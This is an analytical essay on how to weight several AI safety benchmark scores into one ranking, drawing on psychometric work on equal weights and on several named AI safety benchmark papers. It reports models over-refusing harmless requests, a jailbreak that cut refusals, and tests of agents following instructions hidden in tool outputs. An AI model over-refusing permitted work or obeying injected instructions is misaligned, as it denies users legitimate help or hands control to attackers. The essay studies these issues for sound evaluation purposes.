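In a 1950 textbook on mental tests, Harold Gulliksen suggested considering unequal weights only when there are fewer than ten measures, as Connolly (1979) recounts in *A Measurement Model Approach to the Construction of Simple Linear Composite Measures*. By that rule, unequal weights are worth considering for RiskRubric, which has six pillars, and AgentCanary, which has three scores, but not for EmbodiedGovBench, which has 18 metrics.

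*In Top-Down Decisions, Weighting Variables does Not Matter* (1998) applied Wilks's theorem to choosing the top people from a list, and concluded that the ranking stays almost constant whatever the weights. That conclusion is too strong for someone choosing one agent. Even when the scores from two sets of weights have a correlation of 0.96, about one pair of agents in eleven changes order, and pairs with nearly equal scores are the most likely to do so.

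Wilks's result concerns many variables and ordinary weights. Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth asked in 1975 how bad the worst case could be. McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, gives their answer for signals that all correlate at ρ. The squared correlation between equal weights and the best weights cannot fall below

(1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k

as long as none of the best weights is negative. The minimum occurs when the best weights put everything on one signal and ignore the rest. In that case c² equals k − 1, and the formula for r² reduces to Einhorn and Hogarth's bound.

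For two uncorrelated signals, the bound gives a worst-case correlation of 0.71. The correlation is higher when the ideal weights are less extreme. McClelland calculates 0.89 when one signal should have three times the weight of the other, and 0.83 when it should have five times. With eight signals, the worst case falls to 0.62 if they correlate at 0.3 and to 0.35 if they are uncorrelated.

So adding signals improves the typical case but worsens the worst case. With eight signals, equal weights can put seven-eighths of the total weight on signals that predict nothing once the important one is known, compared with half when there are only two signals. An evaluator who suspects that nearly all the predictive power comes from one signal should look at the bound, while one who thinks that all the signals contribute can rely more on Wilks.

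### Wainer's theorem and its mistakes

The best-known version of the argument is Howard Wainer's *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models: It Don't Make No Nevermind* (1976). Wainer wanted to explain the results Dawes and Corrigan had published two years earlier. He believed the explanation lay in regression itself, not in human judges being so inept that any consistent rule would beat them.

Wainer's equal weights theorem applies to k uncorrelated, standardised signals that predict a standardised criterion. It assumes that the best weights are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75. Wainer states that if the evaluator instead uses 0.5 for every signal, the expected loss is less than k/96 of the criterion's variance.

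For one signal, if the best weight is β and the evaluator uses 0.5, the explained variance falls by (β − 0.5)². These losses add up when the signals are uncorrelated, so the expected total for k signals is k times the average of (β − 0.5)². That average is the variance of β, which is spread evenly over an interval of width 1/2, so it equals the width squared divided by 12, or 1/48. The correct expected loss is therefore k/48, twice the printed figure.

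Wainer's figure of 1/96, about 0.010, is half the correct value because he integrated the squared error over the interval but did not divide by the interval's length of one half, as an average requires. The error is at most 0.25, so its square is at most 0.0625, and for errors spread evenly around zero the average square is a third of that maximum, about 0.021. He made the same mistake in his introductory example, in which the best weight is 0.9 and the weight used lies anywhere from 0.8 to 1. He gives an expected loss of 0.00067, but the correct value is 0.0033, five times as large.

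James Laughlin published the correction in 1978. According to Connolly, Robert Pruzek and Brian Frederick showed in the same year that the theorem was much less general than Wainer had claimed, and Wainer replied that he still thought the simplest weights were almost always adequate. McClelland, also writing in 1978, still used the wrong figure and put the loss for two signals at 2/96, or 2.1 percent. It should be 4.2 percent.

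Doubling the loss does not by itself overturn Wainer's conclusion. With weights between 0.25 and 0.75, c is about 0.29, and equal weights still correlate with the best ones at about 0.96. Rozeboom's more serious objection is that the theorem's premises can hold for at most three signals. When signals are uncorrelated and standardised, the share of the criterion's variance that they explain is the sum of their squared best weights, which cannot exceed 1. Weights that vary around an average of 0.5 have squares that average more than 0.25, so the squares of four such weights would add up to more than 1.

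Even assuming three signals that meet Wainer's premises is optimistic. Together they would explain 81 percent of the variance on average, a validity of 0.90, whereas the cross-validated regressions in Dawes's studies had validities between 0.38 and 0.57. Wainer remarked that someone with a single weight above 0.75 probably doesn't need his method, because the criterion is already very predictable. For the same reason, someone with three signals that meet his premises probably doesn't need it either.

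Wainer added that the result holds for any interval of the same width. The absolute loss stays at k/48, but the relative loss depends on where the interval lies. If the best weights lie between 0 and 0.5, which allows for more signals and a less predictable criterion, they explain only k/12 of the variance on average. Equal weights then lose a quarter of what the best weights explain, compared with a thirteenth in Wainer's case, and the correlation between the equally weighted and best-weighted scores drops to 0.87.

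Correlation between the signals does not reduce the expected loss under his assumptions, although he also stated, without a detailed proof, that it does. If each weight varies independently around 0.5, a correlation between two signals is as likely to increase the loss as to reduce it, and the average remains k/48. Positive correlations help because they increase the variance that the two scores share, which makes the same loss a smaller part of the whole. But they also tighten Rozeboom's limit. If the signals correlate at 0.3, only two of them can have weights averaging 0.5.

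### What survives

Rozeboom's more modest version of the claim covers signals whose correlations differ. He replaced the term (1 − ρ)/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) with 1 − α, where α is coefficient alpha, a standard measure of how consistently a set of test items ranks people. The two expressions are equal when all the correlations are the same. For twenty signals with an average correlation of 0.2, the two scores still correlate at about 0.96 even when c is 0.7.

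The average correlation can be misleading, though, when the signals form separate groups. Suppose four signals concern harmful requests and four concern prompt injection, with correlations of 0.7 within each group and zero between the groups. The average over all pairs is 0.3, so the basic formula gives a correlation of 0.96 between scores that use the weights of 20 and 5 percent and scores that use equal weights. If the evaluator gives 20 percent to every signal in one group and 5 percent to every signal in the other, the true correlation is only 0.86, as low as if all eight signals were uncorrelated. If each group instead has two signals at 20 percent and two at 5 percent, the correlation is 0.98.

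Both arrangements apply the same eight weights to the same eight signals. Evaluators tend to choose the one that affects the ranking more, because they usually decide that a whole subject, such as security, matters more than another. Rozeboom's worst-case formula replaces 1 − α with the variance of the second principal component divided by that of the first. Principal components are the independent directions along which agents differ, ordered by how much of the variance each accounts for. In the two-group example, the ratio is 1 because agents differ as much in which group they do well on as in their overall level.

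Small changes to the weights rarely matter. Rozeboom concluded that "second-digit precision in item weighting is generally a waste of effort," provided that the signals are fairly numerous and at least modestly correlated. AgentCanary, which gives outcome safety a weight of 0.6 without explanation, is a less favourable case because it combines only three scores. Even so, if those scores were uncorrelated and equally spread, changing the weight to 0.5 and splitting the rest evenly would give a total that correlates with the published one at 0.98. A weight of 0.8 would give a correlation of 0.96. Li and colleagues could not have justified choosing 0.6 over 0.5 from data on twelve models, but the choice makes little difference to most comparisons.

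### The assumptions behind the result

Equal weights resemble the best weights only if every signal points the right way. Among eight equally useful, uncorrelated signals, reversing the sign of one lowers the equal-weighted score's correlation with the best score from 1 to 0.75. Wainer advised dropping any variable whose direction is unclear. The problem is harder when regression gives a negative weight to a signal that predicts well on its own, as it did to injection resistance in the five-agent example, because checking each signal's direction separately does not reveal such cases.

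The signals must also be on a common scale. RiskRubric's published weights are nearly equal, but if security scores varied three times as much across agents as the other pillars' scores, security would have an effective weight of 60 against 16 for each of the others. The total would then correlate at only about 0.82 with an average of standardised pillars. It would still correlate above 0.99 with a plain average of the raw scores, because security's larger spread gives it extra weight there too. An evaluator who compared the published weights only with a raw average would miss the problem.

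Different weights no longer produce nearly the same ranking when the signals have strong negative correlations, an effect that begins to appear in the last row of the table. McClelland argued that such correlations are usual among the options a decision-maker still has to choose between. If every pair of eight signals has the same correlation, it cannot go below −1/7. At −1/7, every agent has the same total, so equal weights cannot rank them.

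The best weights also must not be too extreme. Positive weights spread evenly between zero and some maximum have a c of at most 0.58, so the 0.6 in the table is already a demanding case. A few very large weights can take c well above 1. If one of eight signals should get ten times the weight of each of the others, c is 1.4, and the correlation with equal weights is 0.83 when the signals correlate at 0.3 and 0.58 when they are uncorrelated. Such a weight may be reasonable for a signal that measures harm directly. Hogarth and Karelaia worked out when using a single variable to choose between two options is better than combining several, and they also identify differences in validity and the correlations between variables as key factors.

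In all these calculations, the best weights are known. When an evaluator has to estimate them, equal weights have a further advantage because they contain no estimation error.

Signals can correlate highly without measuring safety. Connolly gives the example of two measures that correlate at 0.71. If they share only the quality of interest, each has a validity of 0.84 and their average has a validity of 0.91. But they may share only a method, as two intelligence tests do when both depend on how well people read the instructions. In the extreme case, both measures have a validity of zero, and so does any weighted sum of them. A judge model that grades every signal could have the same effect. If it gives polite agents higher marks on all of them, the signals will correlate, and almost any weights will produce nearly the same ranking, which will partly reflect politeness.

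## How many labelled agents does a fitted model need before it beats equal weights?

Equal weights lose only a little accuracy when the signals correlate positively and the best weights are not too extreme. Avoiding this loss requires estimating the best weights from labelled agents, those whose outcome on the criterion is already known, and the estimates contain errors of their own. These errors tend to shrink as the number of labelled agents grows, while the loss from equal weights stays the same. Fitted weights therefore become more accurate than equal weights above some number of labelled agents.

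### The break-even point

Suppose the criterion has a variance of 1 and the best weights explain a share R² of that variance. Equal weights explain R²r², where r is the correlation between the equal-weight score and the best-weighted score. They therefore add R²(1 − r²) to the prediction error.

Least squares adds a different error, because it treats some of the luck in the labelled agents' outcomes as if it were a real pattern. With k normally distributed signals and n labelled agents, the added error for new agents from the same population averages

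(1 − R²)k / (n − k − 1)

The factor 1 − R² is the part of the criterion that the signals cannot predict, which is where the luck comes from. Each weight gives the regression one more way to fit that luck, so the error grows with k, and each further agent averages some of it away. Setting the two errors equal and solving for n gives

n = k + 1 + k(1 − R²) / (R²(1 − r²))

The table applies this to the earlier example of eight signals, where the best weights are 20 percent for four signals and 5 percent for the other four.

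| Correlation between signals | r² | Agents needed if R² = 0.25 | If R² = 0.5 | If R² = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.925 | 329 | 116 | 36 |
| 0 | 0.735 | 100 | 39 | 17 |
| −0.1 | 0.43 | 51 | 23 | 13 |

With R² at 0.5, regression needs about 116 labelled agents to match equal weights when the signals correlate at 0.3, but only about 23 when they correlate at −0.1. It needs the most agents when the signals are positively correlated and the criterion is hard to predict. Incident counts are a noisy criterion when incidents are rare, so an evaluator who fits weights to them can expect a low R², and the left side of the table applies.

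Part of the regression's error is in the overall size of its predictions, which doesn't affect a ranking. Excluding that part lowers the 116 to about 102.

The regression's added error does not depend on how the signals correlate, as long as they correlate the same way among the new agents. A strong correlation between two signals makes their separate weights erratic, but the errors in those weights offset each other. If a new generation of models breaks the pattern, for instance because developers have improved one signal and neglected the other, the errors no longer offset each other and the formula underestimates the regression's added error.

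### Dawes's rule and Dawes's data

Dawes advised that regression needs 15 to 20 cases per predictor before it beats equal weights on cross-validation. For eight signals that means 120 to 160 agents, slightly above the 116 in the table. But the table ranges from fewer than two agents per signal to more than 40, so no single ratio fits every case. Dawes noted that the right ratio depends on how predictable the criterion is and how the predictors correlate.

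The formula explains why regression won in his psychiatric example, with a validity of 0.46 against 0.34 for equal weights. If we treat 0.46 as the best possible validity, R² is 0.21 and equal weights add an error of 0.096. With 11 predictors, regression then breaks even at about 102 patients. The study had 861, so the regression's sampling error was about 0.01.

The same calculation is rougher for the two smaller samples, because their best validities come from regressions tested on the data they were fitted to and must be corrected downward. After the usual correction, the break-even point for the Illinois grades is about 130 students. The study had only 90, so equal weights should have predicted better, and they did. For the Oregon faculty ratings, the break-even point is about 57 students, almost exactly the number in the half-sample Dawes used to fit his regression. The two methods should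 therefore have nearly tied, and much of the gap between 0.48 and 0.38 was probably luck.

### What simulations found

Researchers have mostly studied the question by drawing many samples from an artificial population whose best weights they know. According to *A Monte Carlo Analysis of Ordinary Least Squares Versus Equal Weights* (Ayres, 2020), Frank Schmidt found in 1971 that regression did not overtake equal weights until samples reached about 200 cases. Neil Dorans and Fritz Drasgow put the figure at about 120 in 1978. John Claudy found in 1972 that with only 20 cases, equal weights did best in 16 of his 18 populations.

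Ayres ran new simulations with four predictors, ten populations and samples of 150 and 200. Regression predicted better than equal weights in 16 of the 20 combinations. It predicted worse only in the two populations where all four predictors were equally valid and equally correlated, which made equal weights exactly right. These results fit the break-even formula, which gives between 12 and 82 cases for the other eight populations, well below 150.

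Ayres also found that regression's lead grew when the predictors correlated more strongly. This seems to contradict the table above, but the table keeps the best weights fixed, while Ayres kept each predictor's own validity fixed. If one predictor has a validity of 0.40, three have 0.20, and all four correlate at 0.3, the best weights are 0.35 for the strong predictor and 0.06 for each weak one. If they correlate at 0.5 instead, the weak predictors add no information to the strong one, and their best weights are zero. Positive correlations therefore favour equal weights only if every predictor still adds information that the others lack.

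Dawes later went much further in *The Superiority of Simple Alternatives to Regression for Social Science Predictions* (Dana and Dawes, 2004), where he and Dana concluded that social scientists should use regression weights only with more than 100 cases per predictor or with unusually little error. Otherwise, they should weight predictors equally or by each predictor's own correlation with the criterion. Dana and Dawes drew samples from large real and artificial datasets, derived weights from each sample, and checked how well those weights predicted across the full dataset. By the formula, 100 cases per predictor is about right when R² is 0.25 and r² is 0.97, meaning equal weights are already almost perfect.

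Nelson (2018), in *Simpler Isn't Better*, partly replicated this work but recommends keeping regression when parameters are in a range plausible for social science, unless the researcher has strong prior knowledge of how the variables are related. The Minimally Sufficient blogger, in *Notes on "The Superiority of Simple Alternatives to Regression for Social Science Prediction"* (2018), objects that Dana and Dawes gave a blanket rule for an ordinary trade-off between a fixed bias and a variance that shrinks with data. That objection seems right. Simulations of different populations will give different break-even points, and neither rule shows which population a set of AI agents resembles.

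Davis-Stober (2011), in *A Geometric Analysis of When Fixed Weighting Schemes Will Outperform Ordinary Least Squares*, calculates what proportion of all possible best weights would favour a chosen set of fixed weights over least squares, given the sample size, error variance and predictability. This avoids having to choose a population. The method builds on his 2010 proof, with Dana and David Budescu, that if an evaluator knows nothing about the best weights, the fixed weights with the smallest worst-case error are those of the first principal component. Error here means distance from the best weights, not prediction error. The first-component weights are equal when all signals correlate equally and positively, but may be unequal when the signals form separate groups. An evaluator can calculate them from the signals alone, without any labelled agents.

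### Between equal and fitted weights

An evaluator does not have to choose one method or the other. Suppose the final weights take a share λ from equal weights and the rest from regression. If B is the error that equal weights add and V the error that regression adds, the mixture adds

λ²B + (1 − λ)²V

because the regression's sampling errors average out to zero and so do not interact with the fixed error. This is smallest when λ = V/(B + V), and it then equals BV/(B + V), which is less than either B or V. At break-even, a half-and-half mixture has half the error of either method.

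With eight signals correlating at 0.3 and R² at 0.5, B is 0.0375. With 30 labelled agents, the best mixture of equal and fitted weights is 84 percent equal weights, which reduces the added error to 0.031. With 12 agents, it is 97 percent equal weights, so the fitted weights hardly matter. Because the evaluator does not know B, these shares are only a rough guide to how far to trust the data.

Statisticians usually get a similar effect by penalising large weights. Ridge regression minimises the squared prediction errors plus a constant times the sum of the squared weights. Newman (1977), in *Differential Weighting for Prediction and Decision-Making Studies*, compared it with least squares and equal weights on simulated data. Ridge always predicted better than least squares. Equal weights predicted best only when the true weights were all positive and fairly similar and the sample was smaller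 than about 50. Newman called these conditions very restricted, but they may describe AI evaluation quite well. Most panels have fewer than 50 agents, and evaluators orient every signal so that its weight should be positive, although they cannot assume that the true weights are similar.

As the penalty in ordinary ridge regression grows, the weights shrink towards zero and their proportions approach those of each signal's own correlation with the criterion, so even a very strong penalty does not produce equal weights. Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, reached equal weights with a model that fixes the sign of every weight in advance. As the model's prior (the assumption it starts from) becomes stronger, the ratios between the weights approach 1, and in the limit the data have no effect on them.

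Parpart and colleagues tested the whole range of priors on 20 datasets that psychologists had used to compare simple rules with regression. The task was to predict which of two options scored higher on some outcome, much like judging which of two agents is safer. A prior of intermediate strength did best in all 20 datasets, at every sample size. Even regression with almost no prior beat equal weights when both were given the direction of each variable. In many older comparisons, experts had set these directions for the equal-weight formula, while regression had to estimate them from the data, so some of the success of equal weights came from the experts' knowledge.

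*Robust priors for regularized regression* describes a two-step method that first fits a simple rule to the data, then penalises regression weights for moving away from that rule instead of away from zero. An evaluator could use equal weights as the starting rule and adjust them using labelled agents. It is hard to choose how strong to make the penalty, because cross-validation on a dozen agents gives only an imprecise estimate of the best value.

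### Averages of forecasts

Economists face the same problem when they combine forecasts. A plain average often does better than a combination whose weights are based on the forecasters' past accuracy. Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle and have traditionally explained it by error in estimating the weights. *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (2026), which combines forecasts of how far shares will outperform safe assets, describes the theoretically optimal weights as vulnerable to estimation uncertainty in finite samples.

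According to *From Many Models, One* (2025), Graham Elliott and Liao showed in 2026 that if forecast errors are related in the ways that real data suggest, the best weights may improve only slightly on a plain average, even when nobody has to estimate them. For example, if two forecasters' errors are uncorrelated and have standard deviations of 1 and 1.2, the best weights are 0.59 and 0.41. These give an error variance of 0.59, compared with 0.61 for a plain average.

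*The Simulacrum* (2026) tries to get around the shortage of data by training a neural network on artificial series that mix two kinds of process in known proportions. The network thus learns to estimate weights from cases where the right answer is known. Doing the same for safety scores would require simulating how signals and harm are related, which evaluators do not know.

Forecasters all estimate the same number, so similar weights are a natural starting point for combining their forecasts. Even so, *Optimizing Forecast Combination Weights Using Exponentially Weighted Hit and Win Rate Losses* (2025) points out that company analysts differ in expertise, so some unequal weighting of their forecasts would have a lower variance. Safety signals can measure different behaviours, such as refusing harmful requests and resisting prompt injection, and the forecasting result doesn't imply that these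 deserve similar weights. The parallel with forecasting is much closer when several judge models grade the same behaviour in the same transcripts, and a plain average of the judges is then a sensible default.

### How large is a panel of AI models?

AgentCanary has 12 models, far fewer than any of these thresholds. It needs fewer labelled agents with three scores than it would with eight signals, but break-even is still about 26 agents if the scores correlate at 0.3, the best weights are as unequal as in the example above, and R² is 0.5. With eight signals and 12 agents, the regression's added error would average 1.33, more than the criterion's whole variance, so predicting the average outcome for every agent would be more accurate. Small panels can even give the wrong direction for a relationship. One correlation across seven models reversed when the panel grew to 18.

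Related models make the shortage worse. Suppose a panel has 40 models, five from each of eight developers, and two models from the same developer correlate at 0.7 both on the signals and on the part of the criterion the signals miss. A standard correction for clustered data divides 40 by 1 + 4 × 0.7 × 0.7, which leaves the equivalent of about 14 independent models.

Even the largest collections have this problem. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) gathered answers from 192 language models, 36 of which are Alibaba's Qwen models. Five developers account for 100 of the 192. Counting by developer also understates the overlap, because the collection includes models from Nous Research and NVIDIA that build on Meta's Llama.

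Labelling runs instead of agents gives an evaluator more data, but the fitted weights would not necessarily predict which agents go wrong more often. They would predict which runs go wrong, and much of that depends on which tasks are hard. Twelve models on AgentCanary's 496 tasks produce 5,952 runs, but still only 12 cases for comparing agents.

The evaluator also wants to rank the newest agents, but labelled agents are by definition older. Ayres notes that Dawes and Corrigan suggested in 1974 that equal weights may be preferable when the population is changing, and AI models change much faster than students or job applicants.

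### How stable are fitted weights on safety benchmarks?

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues provide the best direct evidence on fitted weights for AI safety tests, although they weighted the individual prompts within a benchmark and not whole signals. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that treats each model as a test-taker and each prompt as a test item. The chance that a model gives the safe answer depends on its ability θ, the item's difficulty b and the item's discrimination a:

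P(safe answer) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

An item with high discrimination sharply separates more able models from less able ones. Discrimination works as a weight because, if you add up the discriminations of the items a model passes, the total contains all the information in its answers about its ability. If all items discriminate equally, this total ranks models in the same order as the number of items they pass.

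To test stability, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues randomly split the models into two halves and fitted the weights separately in each. They picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half and measured it again in the other. Over ten splits, the items kept an average of only 28 percent of their discrimination on AdvBench and 38 percent on HarmBench, two benchmarks of harmful requests. Some items had scored high only because they happened to divide the first half of the models cleanly. When an item divides the models perfectly, its estimated discrimination grows without limit.

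Priors that discouraged extreme values raised the share kept to 68 percent on AdvBench and 76 percent on HarmBench, so the instability came largely from unrestrained fitting. These priors shrank the discriminations towards typical values but did not make them equal.

The fitted item weights, called discriminations, varied about tenfold within every benchmark. A likelihood-ratio test, which checks whether unequal weights improve the fit by more than chance would, rejected equal weights on all eight benchmarks. The Akaike information criterion (AIC), which adds a small penalty for each extra weight, also favored unequal weights on all eight. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which adds a larger penalty, favored equal weights on seven. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues attribute this to the size of the penalty, since each benchmark adds between 200 and about 1,300 weights and has only about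 170 models. They are probably right that the true weights are unequal, but there may still be too little data to estimate them well, and BIC's larger penalty guards against that.

Predicting the results of models left out of the fitting is a better test. Fitted item parameters helped on this test, but unevenly. With 25 items chosen for the information they provide, the typical error in estimating how strictly a new model refuses was 0.047, compared with 0.062 for 25 random items. For harm that depends on context, the errors were almost the same, at 0.065 and 0.067. With ten items, adaptive tests, which use the answers so far to choose the next item, did clearly better than random selection on several of the eight benchmarks. With 50 items, random selection was as good or better on five of them.

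## Do the safety signals of AI models correlate in the way equal weights require?

When there are few labelled agents, equal weights are sensible only if they stay close to the best weights. This is least likely when the signals correlate negatively. Exam scores and school grades usually correlate positively because both reflect academic ability. In 1978 McClelland objected that people choosing between options rarely have positively correlated signals. His objection applies to AI safety scores, though less evenly than his theory predicts.

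### Trade-offs among the best options

Once a buyer drops the dominated agents (those outside the Pareto frontier), any remaining agent that is better than another on one signal must be worse on some other signal. With only two signals, sorting the remaining agents from best to worst on one sorts them from worst to best on the other. Among these agents, the rank correlation between the two signals is exactly −1, even if the signals correlate positively across the whole market.

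The Pearson correlation can be weaker than that. McClelland estimated it by assuming options spread evenly along the curve x₁ᵃ + x₂ᵃ = 1, with each signal running from 0 to 1. When a is close to 1, a gain on one signal brings a loss of about the same size on the other. When a is 8, the trade-off is so mild that one option scores 0.92 on both. The table applies his formulas to a case where the true weights are 0.75 and 0.25 but the evaluator uses equal weights.

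| Trade-off | Correlation between the signals | Variance of the true score that equal weights account for | Value of the option that equal weights pick, as a share of the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 8 | −0.73 | 38% | 98% |
| a = 3 | −0.86 | 23% | 94% |
| a = 2 | −0.93 | 12% | 89% |

The last row is McClelland's own example, for which he reports that equal weights account for 12.4 percent of the variance in the true score. If the signals were uncorrelated, equal weights would account for 80 percent. The share falls so far because the sum of the two signals hardly varies along the curve. At a correlation of −0.93, using only the more important signal matches the true score better than equal weights do whenever that signal's weight in the true score is above 0.58.

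But the last column shows much smaller losses. On the quarter circle (a = 2), the option that scores highest under equal weights is a balanced one worth 0.71 by the true weights, against 0.79 for the best option. McClelland argued that a correlation is the wrong measure for someone who wants only the best option, since it also counts the order of options that nobody would pick. He added that even a 5 percent loss may be unacceptable when people's health and safety are at stake.

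Equal weights can do worse on a real short list than on a smooth curve of options, because the list may contain no good compromise. In the Denver case, only three of the 80 bullets could rank first under any weighting of stopping power and injury alone, and the two signals correlated at −0.98 across the bullets McClelland counted as candidates. Equal weights would have given someone who weighted stopping power at 0.7 only 65 percent of the available value. In another of his examples, equal weights on 11 attributes of 24 cars picked a car that scored 59 points under the Automobile Club of Southern California's own weights, while the best car scored 68.

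Weights based only on the order of importance did much better. They picked the same car as the club's weights, and for the bullets, weights of two-thirds and one-third in the right order always achieved at least 88 percent of the available value. Reversing the order can lose much of that value. On the quarter circle, swapping 0.75 and 0.25 loses 40 percent of it. An evaluator who knows only which signal matters more can get most of the benefit of weighting.

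Pairwise correlations weaken as the number of signals grows, because an option can offset one strength with small weaknesses on several other signals. McClelland's simulated options came close to the lower limit for equal correlations, −1/(k − 1) for k signals, however mild the trade-off was. For eight signals he found an average of −0.11, which puts Einhorn and Hogarth's worst-case squared correlation at only 0.03. A Massachusetts school board had to choose between six ways to divide a fixed budget among four subjects. The average correlation across its options was −0.33, exactly the limit for four signals, as a fixed budget guarantees. AI developers have no such budget for safety, so data are needed to determine whether their models trade one safety signal against another.

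### Refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones

The clearest trade-off in the data is between refusing harmful requests and avoiding over-refusal. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated 134 models' abilities on eight safety benchmarks and ran a factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying quantities that could account for the correlations among many scores. One factor explained 47 percent of the variance between models, two explained 69 percent and three 77 percent, so a single "safety" quantity fits these benchmarks poorly. They chose three factors but consider only the existence of at least two firmly established.

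The main factor in the safety signals is refusal strictness. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both reward refusing harmful requests, correlate at 0.89. OR-Bench-Hard rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful, and its correlations with the other two are between −0.67 and −0.77. Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more of these harmless ones.

Suppose an evaluator standardises these three signals and adds them up, taking −0.72 for both negative correlations. The variance of the sum is 3 + 2(0.89 − 0.72 − 0.72), or 1.9. The covariance of the sum with OR-Bench-Hard is 1 − 0.72 − 0.72, or −0.44. Dividing this covariance by the square root of 1.9 gives a correlation of −0.32. A model that answers more harmless requests therefore tends to get a lower total, even though that signal's weight is positive. The total correlates at 0.85 with each of the other two benchmarks.

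If the evaluator doubles the weight on OR-Bench-Hard, the benchmark's correlation with the total becomes 0.39. The new total correlates with the old one at only 0.75, so nearly a quarter of model pairs would change order. If all three signals had correlated with each other at 0.5, the two totals would have correlated at 0.98 after the same doubling.

The size of this effect depends on the benchmarks and models used. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analyzed 48 of them, dropping those that barely separated the models or mainly tested answer formatting. Refusal and over-refusal benchmarks had an average correlation of −0.42. It was −0.51 among models released before October 2024 and −0.30 among later ones. If the correlation in the example were −0.42 instead of −0.72, the two totals would correlate at 0.88. If it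 were −0.30, they would correlate at 0.91. The trade-off may be weakening as developers learn to train against it, but each half contains only about 26 models, so the difference could be due to chance.

*Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (Kim et al., 2025) tests 18 models on U-SafeBench, a benchmark of requests that are harmless from most people but dangerous from someone with a particular history, such as a question about lighting fires from a convicted arsonist. A model's safety score is the share of these requests it refuses, and its helpfulness score is the share it fulfils when they come from a healthy adult with no criminal record.

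Across all 18 models, the published scores correlate at −0.63. Only four models are undominated (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3.1), and among those four the correlation is −0.94, almost exactly McClelland's figure for the quarter circle. With standardised scores and equal weights, Claude 3.5 Sonnet comes first, but Llama 3.1 70B comes first if helpfulness gets 54 percent of the weight or more. A change of about four percentage points in the weights would therefore replace a model that refused 64 percent of the dangerous requests with one that refused 18 percent.

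Improving the models can remove a trade-off like this, but changing the weights cannot. When the researchers had each model first work out what it should avoid telling a particular user, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safety score rose from 63.8 to 83.5 percent and its helpfulness from 69.5 to 74.6 percent. It would then beat GPT-4o's original safety score by a wider margin, but would still not beat its helpfulness score. A jailbreak that discouraged refusals cut the models' average safety score from 21.3 to 8.9 percent and raised their average helpfulness from 79.8 to 91.5 percent. It mostly made the models less strict, without making them better at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones.

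Many evaluations miss the trade-off because they measure only one side of it. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) classified 40 agent-safety benchmarks and found that 24 measure safety alone, 12 report usefulness separately, three combine the two in a joint metric, and one tests over-refusal. An evaluator who averages several safety-only benchmarks may find that they correlate positively and that the weights hardly affect the ranking. This would be partly because the average leaves out the signal most likely to change the ranking.

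### Counting one behaviour several times

Doubling the weight on OR-Bench-Hard gives the same ranking as averaging HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, then weighting that average and OR-Bench-Hard equally. An evaluator could honestly describe this total as equally weighted because it treats the two behaviours equally, but the same is true of a total that treats all three benchmarks equally. The two totals correlate at only 0.75.

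It is easy to double count in this way by accident. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues object to plain averages because they give extra weight to whatever several similar benchmarks measure. Five of the eight benchmarks they used officially test whether a model refuses harmful requests, and only one tests over-refusal, so a plain average would give 62.5 percent of the weight to refusing and 12.5 percent to avoiding over-refusal. A developer could also raise that average by making a model refuse more requests of every kind.

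Grouping benchmarks by their official subject only partly solves the problem, so an evaluator has to look at the correlations to see which signals overlap. Do-Not-Answer is meant to test refusal, yet in the factor analysis it groups with TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, and is nearly independent of refusal strictness. AdvBench, another refusal benchmark, groups with Health-ORSC, a benchmark on health requests.

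An evaluator can keep two benchmarks that overlap, because the average of two noisy measurements of the same behaviour is more accurate than either alone. The two can share the weight that the behaviour deserves, and if they overlap closely, the exact division hardly matters. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) found that responses to MultiJail, a benchmark of harmful requests in many languages, vary mainly along one dimension, whatever the type of harm. That dimension accounts for about seven times as much variance as the next. By Rozeboom's worst-case formula, even a score with weights as unequal as the earlier 20 and 5 percent would then correlate at about 0.98 with an equally weighted score.

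The choice of weights matters much more when signals measure different behaviours. The average correlation across the eight benchmarks is only 0.10, and some pairs are far lower. For example, a benchmark of harmful requests in unusual literary styles correlates at −0.56 with TruthfulQA.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues suggest reversing OR-Bench-Hard before averaging, so that a higher score means more refusal on every refusal benchmark. This raises the average correlation among the three in the worked example from −0.18 to 0.78, and a 25-item test then reproduces the ranking of models at 0.96, compared with 0.79 before. The combined score is a better measure of strictness, but a poor measure of safety for anyone who dislikes over-refusal, because it now gives models higher scores for refusing harmless requests. An evaluator can always get high correlations by reversing or dropping the benchmarks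 that lower them, which makes the score easy to measure but not necessarily worth having. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that any combined score contains a choice about how to value these outcomes.

### Agent benchmarks that rank models differently

Most of this evidence comes from chat requests. For agents that use tools, *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared three benchmarks on the same 18 models from 2024 and 2025. In R-Judge, a model reads records of an agent's actions and judges whether they were unsafe. InjecAgent tests whether the model, acting as an agent, follows instructions hidden in the output of its tools. AgentHarm tests whether it carries out harmful multi-step tasks.

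The benchmarks' rankings differ sharply. Llama 3.1 8B has the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models, the second-worst InjecAgent score, and the worst score for recognising harmless records in R-Judge. Random variation in the test items probably doesn't explain this, because each benchmark ranks the models almost identically on either half of its items. But Llama's good AgentHarm score may come from failing at harmful tasks rather than refusing them, because AgentHarm gives a model credit for every part of a harmful task it leaves undone, even if it tried to complete it.

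Invalid outputs complicate InjecAgent scores in a similar way. Only 116 of Llama 3.1 8B's 300 outputs were valid, and it resisted the injection in 32 percent of those. Its score would be 74 percent if all the invalid outputs counted as safe and 12 percent if they all counted as successful attacks. For weak models, the choice of how to count invalid outputs can change a signal more than any plausible choice of weights would.

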